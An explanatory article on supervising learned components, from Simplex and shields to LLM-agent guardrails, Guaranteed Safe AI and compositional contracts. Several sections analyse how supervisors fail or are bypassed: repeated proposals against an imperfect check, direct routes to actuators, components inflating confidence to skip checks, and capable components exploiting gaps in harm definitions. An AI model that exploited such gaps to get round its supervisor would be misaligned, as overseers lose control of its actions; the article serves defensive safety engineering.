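If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, neither design guarantees safety, but Synergistic Simplex carries more risk. Let *f*₁ be the chance that the lane fault causes an accident by itself, *f*₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does when nothing corrects it, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the supervisor. The chances of an accident, with made-up values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, are then:

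| Design | Chance of an accident if both fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 92% |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 56% |

The extra risk that Bansal and colleagues call marginal is small only if *f*₃ is small. Their definition of independence doesn't make joint failures rare. In their tests, one neural network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same camera and laser data, so an unusual scene could cause errors in both at once.

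Those tests used a driving simulator and made the network miss a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unsupervised network crashed in all ten runs. Both supervised designs stopped every time without crashing, but never finished the route. With the obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex finished one run in ten and Synergistic Simplex finished seven, again without a crash. In a second simulator, where the planner could respond to the supervisor's constraints, the car finished 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its own lane. All the obstacles stood still, as the proof requires, and the sensors and lane detection always worked.

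### Supervising events instead of motion

Many learned components issue commands to software, where there is no speed or distance to measure. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory for such systems in the 1980s. They described the system being controlled as an automaton, a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. The supervisor can block controllable events but has to accept uncontrollable ones.

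Suppose a language-model agent moves a customer's record from an old database to a new one. Until the agent has checked the new copy, it may turn out to be corrupt.

| State | Events the supervisor can block | Events it can't block |
|---|---|---|
| Old copy only (start) | copy → both, unchecked; delete old → lost | |
| Both, unchecked | check → both, checked; delete old → new only, unchecked | new copy corrupt → old copy only |
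| Both, checked | delete old → finished | |
| New only, unchecked | check → finished | new copy corrupt → lost |

To ensure that the record is never lost, a supervisor must do more than block the agent from deleting the old copy before making a new one. The agent could still copy the record and delete the original without checking the new copy. If that copy turned out to be corrupt, the record would be lost, and the supervisor would have had no way to prevent the corruption.

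Ramadge and Wonham's controllability condition rules out this mistake. Let *K* be the set of event sequences that the designer wants to permit, including the beginning of each sequence. The condition is that

if *s* is in *K*, *σ* is uncontrollable, and *σ* can follow *s*, then *sσ* is in *K*.

They proved that a supervisor can permit exactly the sequences in *K* if and only if this condition holds. Here it fails if *K* contains every sequence that doesn't lose the record, because "copy, delete old" is in *K* but can be followed by "new copy corrupt", which gives a sequence outside *K*. When the condition fails, *K* always has a largest part that satisfies it, though that part is sometimes empty.

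The procedure for finding it starts with the forbidden state, "lost", and adds every state from which an uncontrollable event leads there. Here the only such state is "new only, unchecked". The procedure then repeats this step for the added states until there are no more to add, and in this example there are none. The supervisor blocks every controllable event that leads into one of these states, so the agent may delete the old copy only after a check. The remaining states serve the same purpose as a recoverable set, because no uncontrollable event can lead out of them.

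If the company removes the checking tool, the supervisor still has to forbid every deletion, so the agent can make copies but never finish the job. Ramadge and Wonham call a system blocking if it can reach a state from which it can no longer complete its task. A non-blocking supervisor ensures that the agent can always finish, but even with the tool available, the agent might never use it.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

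In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it takes many bad actions. A shield is a supervisor that blocks the dangerous ones. Engineers compute it from a safety rule and a model of the system being controlled, treating control as a game against the environment. They first remove the unsafe states, then any state where every available action might lead to a removed state. They repeat the second step until there are no more states to remove. In each remaining state, the learner has at least one safe action.

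Simplex starts with a given fallback and finds the states that the fallback can handle. A shield calculation instead finds the largest set of states that at least one strategy could handle, along with the actions that stay inside that set, so nobody needs to design a fallback. But it needs a complete model with a manageable number of states, and that number grows quickly as parts are added. Counting "finished" and "lost", the database example has six states for one record, so ten records have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combined states.

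Some shields offer the learner only safe actions, while others replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. With the second kind, what the learner trains on matters a good deal, as Phan and colleagues found when they trained controllers to balance an upright pendulum. In one method, the controller trained on the safe action that the supervisor substituted for each unrecoverable one. In the other, the controller trained on its own unrecoverable action with a penalty attached, although the plant never carried out that action.

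After a million training steps, each controller was tested without a supervisor from 1,000 starting positions. The controllers trained on replacements took an unrecoverable action in every test, while those trained with penalties never did. The first group's failures show that a learner can appear safe with a supervisor while depending on it completely, probably because it never learned what was wrong with its own proposals. The result was the same with two learning algorithms, though only on this one simple task.

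### When the supervisor is learned too

Nobody can write down a complete model of the web or of a conversation. Most safeguards for language models instead classify outputs as harmful or harmless and block the harmful ones. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) object that refusing to act can itself cause harm, as when an agent stops steering a fast car near an obstacle.

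Their alternative, ReGuard, has both a monitor and a fallback. It starts from a margin *ℓ*(*s*), the distance from failure in state *s*, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is

*V* = max over strategies of (min over time of *ℓ*)

which is the closest that the system will ever come to failure under the best possible strategy. If *V* is negative, failure is unavoidable. The states where *V* is zero or more therefore form the largest possible recoverable set, and the strategy that achieves the maximum is the ideal fallback.

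An exact solution would give the same guarantee as Simplex. But Pandya and colleagues can't calculate *V* exactly for an agent that sees the world only as text, so they used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a small language model with a billion parameters to estimate it. That model is both the monitor and the fallback.

In the driving task, the model reads a description of the car's surroundings and chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight between obstacles. With ReGuard in control the whole time, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, with little time to reason and no special training, succeeded in 39.5%. Even a version of ReGuard that received the car's exact position failed in 13.2% of runs and succeeded in 85.2%, so some starting positions may have made failure unavoidable.

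The monitor recognised 99% of the actions from which its fallback kept the car safe, but flagged only 56% of those from which the fallback failed. The induction proof requires the supervisor to catch every action from which the fallback would fail, because permitting one can take the system out of the recoverable set. With a learned monitor and a learned fallback, the proof no longer applies, leaving only a failure rate measured in one simulator.

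Pandya's group put the same guardrail around several language models driving a car, without retraining it for each one. With every model, the car arrived safely more often than it did with the other safeguards they tested. But the failure rate with one model doesn't bound the rate with another, which may get the car into different situations.

The experiments support one lesson from Simplex, that the monitor has to fit the fallback. Combining a good steering policy with a separately trained monitor that looked only one step ahead hardly improved the success rate. The monitor raised the alarm when the next action would cause a crash, which was too late for the steering policy to prevent it.

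In another task, the guardrail could only advise a simulated human driver. It was given the correct steering choice, so its job was to persuade. When it gave advice only if it judged the driver's intended action dangerous, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% of runs. With a driver who responded only to advice that sounded urgent, they fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. A supervisor that can't override the other component depends on how that component responds to advice, which may change with the next version.

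In the shopping task, an agent had to bring a cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the untrained model it was built from. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. With only eight carts, a difference of two is weak evidence that the training helped.

This task doesn't need a learned supervisor, because the recoverable set is easy to calculate. With *k* removals left, a cart is recoverable exactly when its total without the *k* most expensive items is below $50. Suppose one removal is left and the cart holds items worth $30, $25 and $20. Removing the $20 item would leave $55, so the supervisor blocks that choice and removes the $30 item instead, which leaves $45. A few lines of ordinary code could do this for any shopping agent, and the induction proof would apply to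 every cart that was recoverable at the start.

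## When the guarantee survives any learned component

The Simplex proof holds for any learned controller, but it assumes that the supervisor has access to the plant's exact state and checks one proposal per step. A supervisor above a language model usually has to infer the state from incomplete evidence and check another proposal each time it rejects one. Wan and colleagues worked out when the supervisor alone can still guarantee safety in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026).

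### Repeated tries at an imperfect check

Call an action unsafe if it breaks the safety rule or leaves the system in a state from which the fallback can't protect it. Suppose a supervisor tests each proposal separately and wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions. A learned component that makes one unsafe proposal and then gives up has a 5% chance of getting it through. If it makes *k* different unsafe proposals, and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

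1 − 0.95ᵏ

which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50.

This can happen even if the component isn't malicious, because many planners try again after a rejection, and many language-model systems generate several candidates and use the best one that passes.

If each try has a 5% chance of error, the risk over several tries depends on whether the errors coincide. If one misread sensor causes all of them, 10 tries are no riskier than one. If no two errors happen together, the chances add up to 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. An engineer who knows only the 5% figure can therefore conclude only that the risk from 10 tries is between 5% and 50%.

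### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues fix this by having the supervisor certify a set of permitted actions before each decision. The relevant error rate is then the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. If that chance is 5%, the learned component can propose a thousand actions at that decision and the risk of permitting an unsafe one is still at most 5%, because the set doesn't change between proposals.

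With ten possible actions and a separate test for each, a simple way to keep the chance of any test being wrong to at most 5% is to cut each test's error rate to 0.5%. This works whether or not the errors are independent. But stricter tests usually reject more safe actions too.

The supervisor can't test every steering angle separately, because there are infinitely many. It can instead estimate a range of states the plant might be in and permit only the actions that are safe in all of them. If a car is between 38 and 42 metres from a wall, the supervisor permits only what would be safe at 38 metres.

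Wan and colleagues proved that this is the right quantity to control. For any single decision,

worst chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal = chance that the permitted set contains an unsafe action

where the worst case is over every possible learned component. The proof has two halves. The plant carries out a proposal only if it is in the set, so if the proposal was unsafe, the set contained an unsafe action. The left side therefore can't be larger than the right. For the other half, imagine a component that knows the plant's true state and can read the permitted set. Whenever the set contains an unsafe action, this component proposes it, so the two sides are equal.

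Real components have much less information than that, but the result covers them all, including versions that nobody has trained yet. A limit on unsafe proposals that holds for every component therefore requires controlling this chance. The requirement concerns unsafe actions rather than accidents, since an action can leave the fallback unable to help and still do no harm if nothing else goes wrong.

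### The risk over a whole run

For a run of many decisions, the chance of breaking the safety rule is at most

Γ + Σ*ε*ₜ + *η*

with one term for each thing that can fail. The figures in this table are made up, for a run of 1,000 decisions.

| Term | What fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Γ | At some point in the run, the true state is outside the estimated range | 0.1% |
| Σ*ε*ₜ | At step *t*, the supervisor permits an action that isn't safe in every state in the range | 0.001% per step, 1% in total |
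| *η* | The fallback, or the proof that it works, fails | 0.1% |

Most of the 1.2% total comes from the middle term. That term disappears if the supervisor uses a fixed calculation that can't permit an action without checking it against the whole range, which reduces the total to 0.2%. Wan and colleagues recommend this design, in which the only statistical part of the supervisor is its estimate of the state. Simplex is the special case where the supervisor knows the state exactly, so only *η* remains.

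Γ is easy to underestimate because it covers the whole run. If an estimate is guaranteed only a 99.9% chance of being right at each step, adding up the 0.1% chances of error over 1,000 steps gives a bound of 100%, which is useless. The range also has to be right for every measured quantity at once. With 13 quantities and a 95% range for each, all 13 ranges are right only 51% of the time if the errors are independent. If the errors are bell-shaped but not assumed to be independent, the engineer would have to widen each range from 1.96 to 2.89 standard deviations to be 95% sure of all 13.

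The bound doesn't depend on the learned component, so it still holds if engineers retrain the component or swap it in the middle of a run, even for a hostile one. A poor component does make the system less useful. It makes more proposals outside the permitted set, so the fallback acts more often and less work gets done.

### No way round the supervisor

The guarantee assumes that the component can reach the plant only through the supervisor. If it can reach the actuators directly in 1% of decisions, and always chooses an unsafe action when it does, at least 1% of decisions lead to unsafe actions, however good the supervisor is. Such routes can open by accident. In 2026, Anthropic found that a misconfiguration had left test systems connected to the internet.

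A component can also bypass the supervisor by influencing it. Suppose an engineer saves time by skipping the supervisor's check whenever the component reports high confidence. This may work well for years with a cautious component, but a new version that always reports high confidence would in effect switch the supervisor off. The component can safely narrow the choice, for example by suggesting a few actions that the supervisor compares with its own permitted set. But if the component's reports can add actions to that set, someone has to prove that the set stays safe whatever the component reports. Synergistic Simplex has this problem when it uses learned lane boundaries to decide whether an obstacle matters.

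The theorem also covers only one supervisor on one route. An agent that can send email, run code and spend money might have a separate supervisor for each. Each supervisor's inferences about the situation would then depend on what the others have allowed, and Wan and colleagues note that their accounting of the risk would have to be redone.

### When two situations look alike

A supervisor can keep the risk low by permitting almost nothing. Whether it can also be useful depends on what it can observe.

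Suppose an agent proposes to delete a database. The database is either a test copy, which the agent may delete, or the live one, which it may not. Let

- *α* be the chance that the supervisor permits the deletion when the database is live (false admission)
- *β* be the chance that it forbids the deletion when the database is a test copy (lost usefulness)
- *δ* measure how well the evidence distinguishes the two cases.

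More exactly, *δ* is the largest difference that the choice of database can make to the chance of any observable event. It is 0 if the two databases look identical and 1 if some sign always tells them apart. Wan and colleagues proved that

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

The supervisor permits the deletion of a test copy with probability 1 − *β*. Its decision depends only on what it observes, so replacing the test copy with the live database can lower that probability by at most *δ*. The probability *α* that it permits the deletion of the live database is therefore at least 1 − *β* − *δ*.

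Suppose 80% of live databases have a "production" label, and so do 10% of test copies, because somebody copied the label along with the data. If the label is the only evidence, *δ* is 0.7. A supervisor that forbids the deletion of anything with the label permits 20% of the disastrous deletions (*α* = 0.2) and blocks 10% of the harmless ones (*β* = 0.1). The three numbers add up to 1, so no other rule can reduce one error without increasing the other. Without any labels, a supervisor that permits 90% of the harmless deletions also permits 90% of the disastrous ones. Reducing *α* to 0.01 while keeping *β* at 0.1 requires evidence with a *δ* of at least 0.89.

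More evidence may help only slowly. Suppose a machine has two possible states whose average sensor readings differ by a tenth of the sensor's typical random error. If the errors are normally distributed, *T* independent readings give a *δ* of at most 0.05√*T*, so reaching 0.89 takes at least 317 readings. If the average reading is the same in both states, no number of readings will help, just as weighing a bottle a second time on a crude scale gave the controller no new information.

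If the supervisor may not knowingly accept a risk, there are three ways to work within this limit. Engineers can rule out the dangerous case in advance, for instance by giving the agent a password that works only on the test server. The supervisor can restrict the agent to actions that are safe in both cases, such as archiving the database so that someone can restore it. Or the supervisor can use the fallback, which here might mean leaving the database alone and asking a person. With all three, it remains unknown which database it is, and each has a drawback. The password permanently limits what the agent can do, the archive takes up storage, and the fallback requires a person to answer.

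A company could also accept a small chance of deleting live data. That may be reasonable if it has good backups, but mathematics can't determine how much risk the company should take.

### Which assumptions fail in practice

The theorem lets engineers freely replace the component that proposes actions, but not a learned component that estimates the state, because a new estimator changes Γ. Self-driving cars often have learned components in both roles. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that the effects of sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions carry over from learned perception into the explicit description of objects and positions that a supervisor reasons about. The paper recommends that a perception component that outputs "pedestrian" also give its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable, and that it report "unknown"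 when those conditions don't hold. This helps only if the uncertainty estimates are reliable in unfamiliar scenes, which are the hardest to test.

A new proposer can make the perception component's error estimates wrong even if that component stays the same. A more aggressive driving program, for example, may put the car in situations where the errors are larger. Wan and colleagues point out that error ranges calibrated with one program in control don't by themselves give a bound that holds for every proposer. Ranges based on hard physical limits to the sensor's error do give such a bound, but few people can supply those limits for a neural network that interprets camera images. This makes it much easier to swap proposers freely in a system with simple sensors.

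The supervisor's model of the world can also be wrong. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that such a model is safe to use. Errors can enter through the observations, the memory or the predictions, lead to unsafe decisions, and persist when the model is updated. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give a simple way to account for model errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* per step, a plan that is provably safe according to the model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ over *n* steps. With an error probability of 0.1% per step, this lower bound is only 37% over 1,000 steps. Raising it to 99% requires an error probability of about 0.001% per step.

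Someone still has to establish *ε*, and it can change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people who drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The system's success would then make its model of other drivers out of date. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should keep refining its model while it works and maintain a simplified version that software can check formally. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error that the simplification introduced. That would quantify one source of error, but the paper presents the full combination as a vision, not a finished method.

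An incomplete definition of harm is worse in one respect, because the bound has no term for it. Suppose an agent must never delete a customer's record. If it overwrites every field with blanks, it obeys the rule, and the supervisor allows it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that easily measured substitutes for it tend to diverge from actual harm when a system optimises for them (Goodhart's law). A more capable component is more likely to find harmful actions that the rule allows. Upgrading the component may therefore increase the harm that the bound doesn't cover, even though the bound stays the same.

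Safety is sometimes easier to define for the whole system than for its parts. Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, but a collision is fairly easy to define. Harmful advice from a chatbot has no equally simple test, because the harm may depend on who follows the advice and what happens next.

The last assumption is a safe fallback. Its failure probability *η* has to hold for every possible component, because the component influences how often the fallback acts and from which states. Suppose each use of the fallback fails independently with probability 1 in 10,000. If a component triggers it 10 times, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1%, but if a component triggers it 1,000 times, the chance is 9.5%. If an engineer calculated *η* from the old component's behavior, the guarantee would still depend on the component. The proof also covers the fallback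 only if every earlier permitted set was sound. If an unsafe action got through earlier, the system may already be in a state that the fallback can't handle.

Many agents have no better fallback than stopping and asking a person, which isn't safe halfway through moving a hospital's patient records.

### Extending the idea to general AI

Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to give general-purpose AI the kind of guarantee that engineers want for aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, use the name for systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

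One example is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to do the same as the C program and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model needs to cover only the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A household robot is much harder, because its specification includes not harming people and its world model has to cover homes with many different layouts.

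As in Wan and colleagues' theorem, the AI can be a black box, but the other parts of the system have to meet certain requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models from no model at all, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models fully audited by experts or proved consistent with the laws of physics. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing scores 1 or 2, and a strong guarantee requires at least 8. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible cases it hasn't covered. At level 9, it has a proven limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10, the proof is short enough for people to read.

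They argue that testing can't replace this, because testers can miss failures that users or attackers then find. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% per decade fail now that engineers have better theory. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because bridge engineers had to model steel and wind, and most of what makes AI dangerous involves people.

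Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can list everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. This is sound, but it can make the system very cautious. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from a car's path and might step towards it at 3 metres per second. The pedestrian could reach the path in 0.67 seconds. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can be sure of stopping by then only if it is going slower than 5.3 m/s, or 19 km/h. Human drivers pass pedestrians at 50 km/h because they assume that people rarely walk into the road without looking. A verifier can use that assumption too, but then somebody has to find out how often people do this.

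They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people could inspect such a model, or that they would have it before the dangerous AI exists. Their best point is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine those assumptions.

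### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that certain bugs would not make the lander's software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor broke. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

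Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it will never make anything harmful. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need a detailed map of the body to start from, and mapping a millionth of one human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson doubts that AI will solve these problems in time, because an AI that could do so might already be too dangerous.

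Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a guarantee needs a model that is never wrong but can be imprecise. For example, a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. For a virus, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the check shows that it can't infect anyone, without simulating a human body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

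This answers the claim that one would need to simulate a whole body, though Ammann concedes that nobody can yet do the check. It also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson had mentioned that someone might use a gene-editing tool to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, in which case the sequence wouldn't need to get in by itself. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposed a much simpler approach in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would make nothing else. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine follows a list, at least if nobody tampers with it. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof wouldn't protect against mistakes in its list.

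Dickson also says the proposal's supporters promise failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British government programme based on the proposal, answered that the approach doesn't depend on this, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. The original paper supports that reading, since it counts a proven upper limit on the probability of failure as a guarantee. It even accepts an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

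A buyer also needs a way to know that a machine is the one described in the proof, with no faulty parts or hidden back doors. Ammann would use tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography that ties each proof to a particular system. The buyer would still be relying on the no-bypass assumption, which cryptography can't establish if the hardware has a route around the supervisor that the proof left out.

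Ammann's reply also relies on a monitor that compares the world with the model and switches to a backup when they differ. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, commented that such a monitor would be pointless if one had a guarantee. This goes too far, because every guarantee has assumptions and it makes sense to monitor them. But the monitor has to detect the difference while the backup can still help, and the proof that the backup works also depends on a model. Hatfield-Dodds's more serious objection is that nobody has shown that a cautious model can permit enough to be useful, and in the same comment Hatfield-Dodds calls the whole approach "vaporware". In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that biology is too poorly understood to model this way, and that verified software is welcome but no substitute for working on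 AI safety.

Ammann and Dickson disagree less than they seem to. Ammann expects the approach to work for electrical grids, supply chains and software, where people already understand the system well, but she doesn't think it suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Dickson expects verification to keep making drones and cars safer without ever proving that they won't crash. They disagree most about how much AI can speed up writing models and specifications.

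### Where the British programme stands

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of the original paper. The plan was to show that advanced AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". This gatekeeper is a supervisor in the sense used here.

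ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple has since cancelled a strand of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems, because he expected ordinary commercial models to gain most of the same abilities soon. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

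ARIA has also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects will continue to completion. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to demonstrate a way of providing AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. But AI advanced faster than the agency had projected, which disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. The agency is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

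ARIA attributes this shift to the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of modelling the world, so it doesn't show that Dickson was right. But it does move the programme to where his objection is weakest. Software is already made of symbols, so a model of it can be nearly exact, apart from the hardware it runs on. An earlier American military programme also provides a good precedent. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

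AI has made proofs much easier to produce. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a team that used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, in a proof-checking language called Lean. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. As proofs get easier, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people still have to check carefully. As a small example, a program that returned every file unchanged, without compressing it, would also satisfy the zlib theorem.

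## Hierarchies that give subtasks to learned components

A supervisor can stop a learned component from crashing a car, but it can't make the component reach the destination. To guarantee that a system reaches a goal, engineers can divide the job into subtasks, train a component for each one, and let a simple controller choose which component runs next. This guarantee depends on how often each component succeeds, so it can't hold for every possible component, whereas a supervisor's guarantee can. Engineers can test each component separately, and after an update they may need to retest only the one that changed.

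### A maze divided into rooms

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) works out the mathematics of such a hierarchy for components that learn by reinforcement. In its main example, an agent has to get from the top left corner of a maze to the bottom left corner with a probability of at least 0.95. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the attempt. Each component learns to cross one room.

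Each component has a contract, which is a promise of a result given stated conditions at its start. The contract specifies

- entry conditions, the states in which the component may start
- exit conditions, the states that count as finishing
- a time limit
- a probability *p*.

The component satisfies its contract if, from every entry state, it reaches an exit state within the time limit with probability at least *p*.

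The components also have to fit together. For any two of them, either all of the first's exit states must be entry states of the second, or none may be. Suppose one component may stop anywhere in a doorway, but the next can start only from the left half. The rule forbids this pair because whether the second could start would depend on where the first had stopped. The designer could train the second component to start from anywhere in the doorway, or require the first to stop in the left half. In a version of the maze with a rolling ball, the conditions limited the ball's speed as well as its position, because a fast-moving ball is hard for the next component to control.

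Because of this rule, the controller can treat each doorway as a single state. Neary and colleagues call the resulting map the high-level model. When the controller chooses a component, the model moves to the next doorway with that component's probability *p*, and otherwise to a failure state it cannot leave. The maze has 12 components, so the model needs only 12 probabilities, and finding the best route is a standard calculation.

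### Why the real system does at least as well as the model

Neary and colleagues proved that if every component satisfies its contract, then for any rule the controller uses to choose components,

chance that the real system reaches the goal ≥ chance that the model reaches the goal

The proof follows a route one component at a time. At the start, the real system and the model are both in the first state with probability 1. Suppose the real system is at least as likely as the model to get through the first few components. The state where the last of these stops is an entry state for the next component, so the next component succeeds with probability at least *p*. The real system is therefore also at least as likely as the model to get through one more component. If the controller sometimes takes different routes, the proof adds up their probabilities. This counts no run twice, because each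 run follows only one route.

This proof doesn't assume that the components fail independently. The state in which one component finishes may affect how well the next one does, but the contract allows for this by requiring a success probability of at least *p* from every entry state.

When three components run in sequence, the model's chance of success is the product of their probabilities. If all three have the same target, each must succeed with a probability of about 0.983 for the sequence to reach 0.95.

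### Setting targets and revising them

The designer specifies only the overall target. A program then looks for the smallest set of component targets that would meet it on some route, and repeats these steps:

1. It trains the component that is furthest below its target.
2. It estimates that component's success rate from 300 trial runs.
3. It recalculates all the targets. No target may be lower than what a component already achieves, and once a component has used up its training allowance, its target may not be higher than that either.

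The program stops when the model predicts that the system will meet the overall target, or when no possible set of targets would meet it.

In the first experiment, every action had a 10% chance of turning into a different one. The program began with the shortest route, which ran straight down through the lava rooms and needed four components. One of them had to succeed 97% of the time in a lava room but had reached only 88% after its full allowance of 500,000 training steps. Even if the other three had been perfect, the model would have predicted at most 88% success for that route. The program switched to a longer route that avoided the lava and set a target of 99% for each of its five components, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. Once the components reached 99%, the system met its overall target. Its measured success rate stayed close to the model's predictions throughout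 training.

The program made the same switch when the agent saw only a small picture of its surroundings. This time the lava component reached 94%, and the model predicted 91% for the whole route, four points below the actual result.

Dividing the task also made learning faster. In the first maze, the hierarchy needed fewer than 2 million training steps, while a single learner that had to cross the whole maze needed about 30 million. With the rolling ball, the hierarchy needed 450,000 steps, and a single learner was still failing after 13 million. Neary and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fair, because the hierarchy started with a list of subtasks.

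A last experiment tested whether components could be reused. The researchers built four mazes from the same six rooms. The program trained three components for the first maze, then reused two of them in the second and trained one more. By the fourth maze it had every component it needed, and before the system had taken a step there, it correctly predicted that the system would meet the 95% target. A contract should allow this kind of reuse, although it helped that the rooms were exact copies.

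### Small failures over many steps

Small error rates compound over the steps of a job, as they do over repeated calls to a model. A job with 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the job to succeed 95% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 1,950 tries.

Engineers often know how frequently each step fails in real runs but not whether the failures are independent. They can still say that

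overall success ≥ 1 − (sum of the steps' failure probabilities)

As with repeated tries at a supervisor's check, the risk is highest if no two failures coincide and lowest if they all do.

| Steps | Success rate of each step | Overall, if failures never coincide | Overall, if failures are independent | Overall, if failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.3% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
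| 100 | 99% | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 95.0% | 95.1% | 99.95% |

When failures are rare enough, it hardly matters whether the steps fail independently, and the simple lower bound on overall success (one minus the sum of the steps' failure probabilities) is almost as good as the product of their success probabilities. But with 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the bound is useless because it equals zero.

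These figures assume that one failed step makes the whole job fail. If the controller can detect a failure and restore the conditions in which the step began, it can order a second attempt. With 100 independent steps at 99%, retrying each failed step once would raise overall success from 37% to 99%. If the controller detected only half of the failures, overall success would be 60%. Both figures assume that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is doubtful if the component failed because it misread its input. Having several components vote on each step can also make it more reliable.

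### How contracts fail

Neary and colleagues' theorem requires a success rate that holds from every entry state, but their 300 trial runs started from randomly chosen entry states and so measured an average. Suppose the second of two components always succeeds from the left half of a doorway and succeeds 80% of the time from the right half, so that it averages 90% in tests. If the first component succeeds 99% of the time and stops evenly across the doorway, the system succeeds 89% of the time. If engineers then replace the first component with one that always succeeds but always stops in the right half, the system's success rate falls to 80%, even though one component has improved and the other is unchanged.

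A contract with *p* = 0.8 for the second component would have been correct with both versions of the first. But testers have to find the worst entry state to write that contract. If the component always fails from a region that covers 0.5% of its entry states, there is a 22% chance that none of 300 random trials will start there.

A component can also score above its true success rate by luck. One that succeeds 98% of the time has about a 15% chance of scoring 99% or better in 300 trials, and five such components in a row would succeed only about 90% of the time. The program is more likely to accept a lucky score because it tests again after each round of training and stops once the scores are high enough. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough and say they are good enough for deciding what to train next. The experiments support that, but such rough estimates are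 not enough for a guarantee.

Conditions can also change after testing. A component trained on a floor where 10% of actions go wrong may do much worse on a more slippery floor. If the entry conditions list only position and speed, the controller cannot detect that the contract no longer applies.

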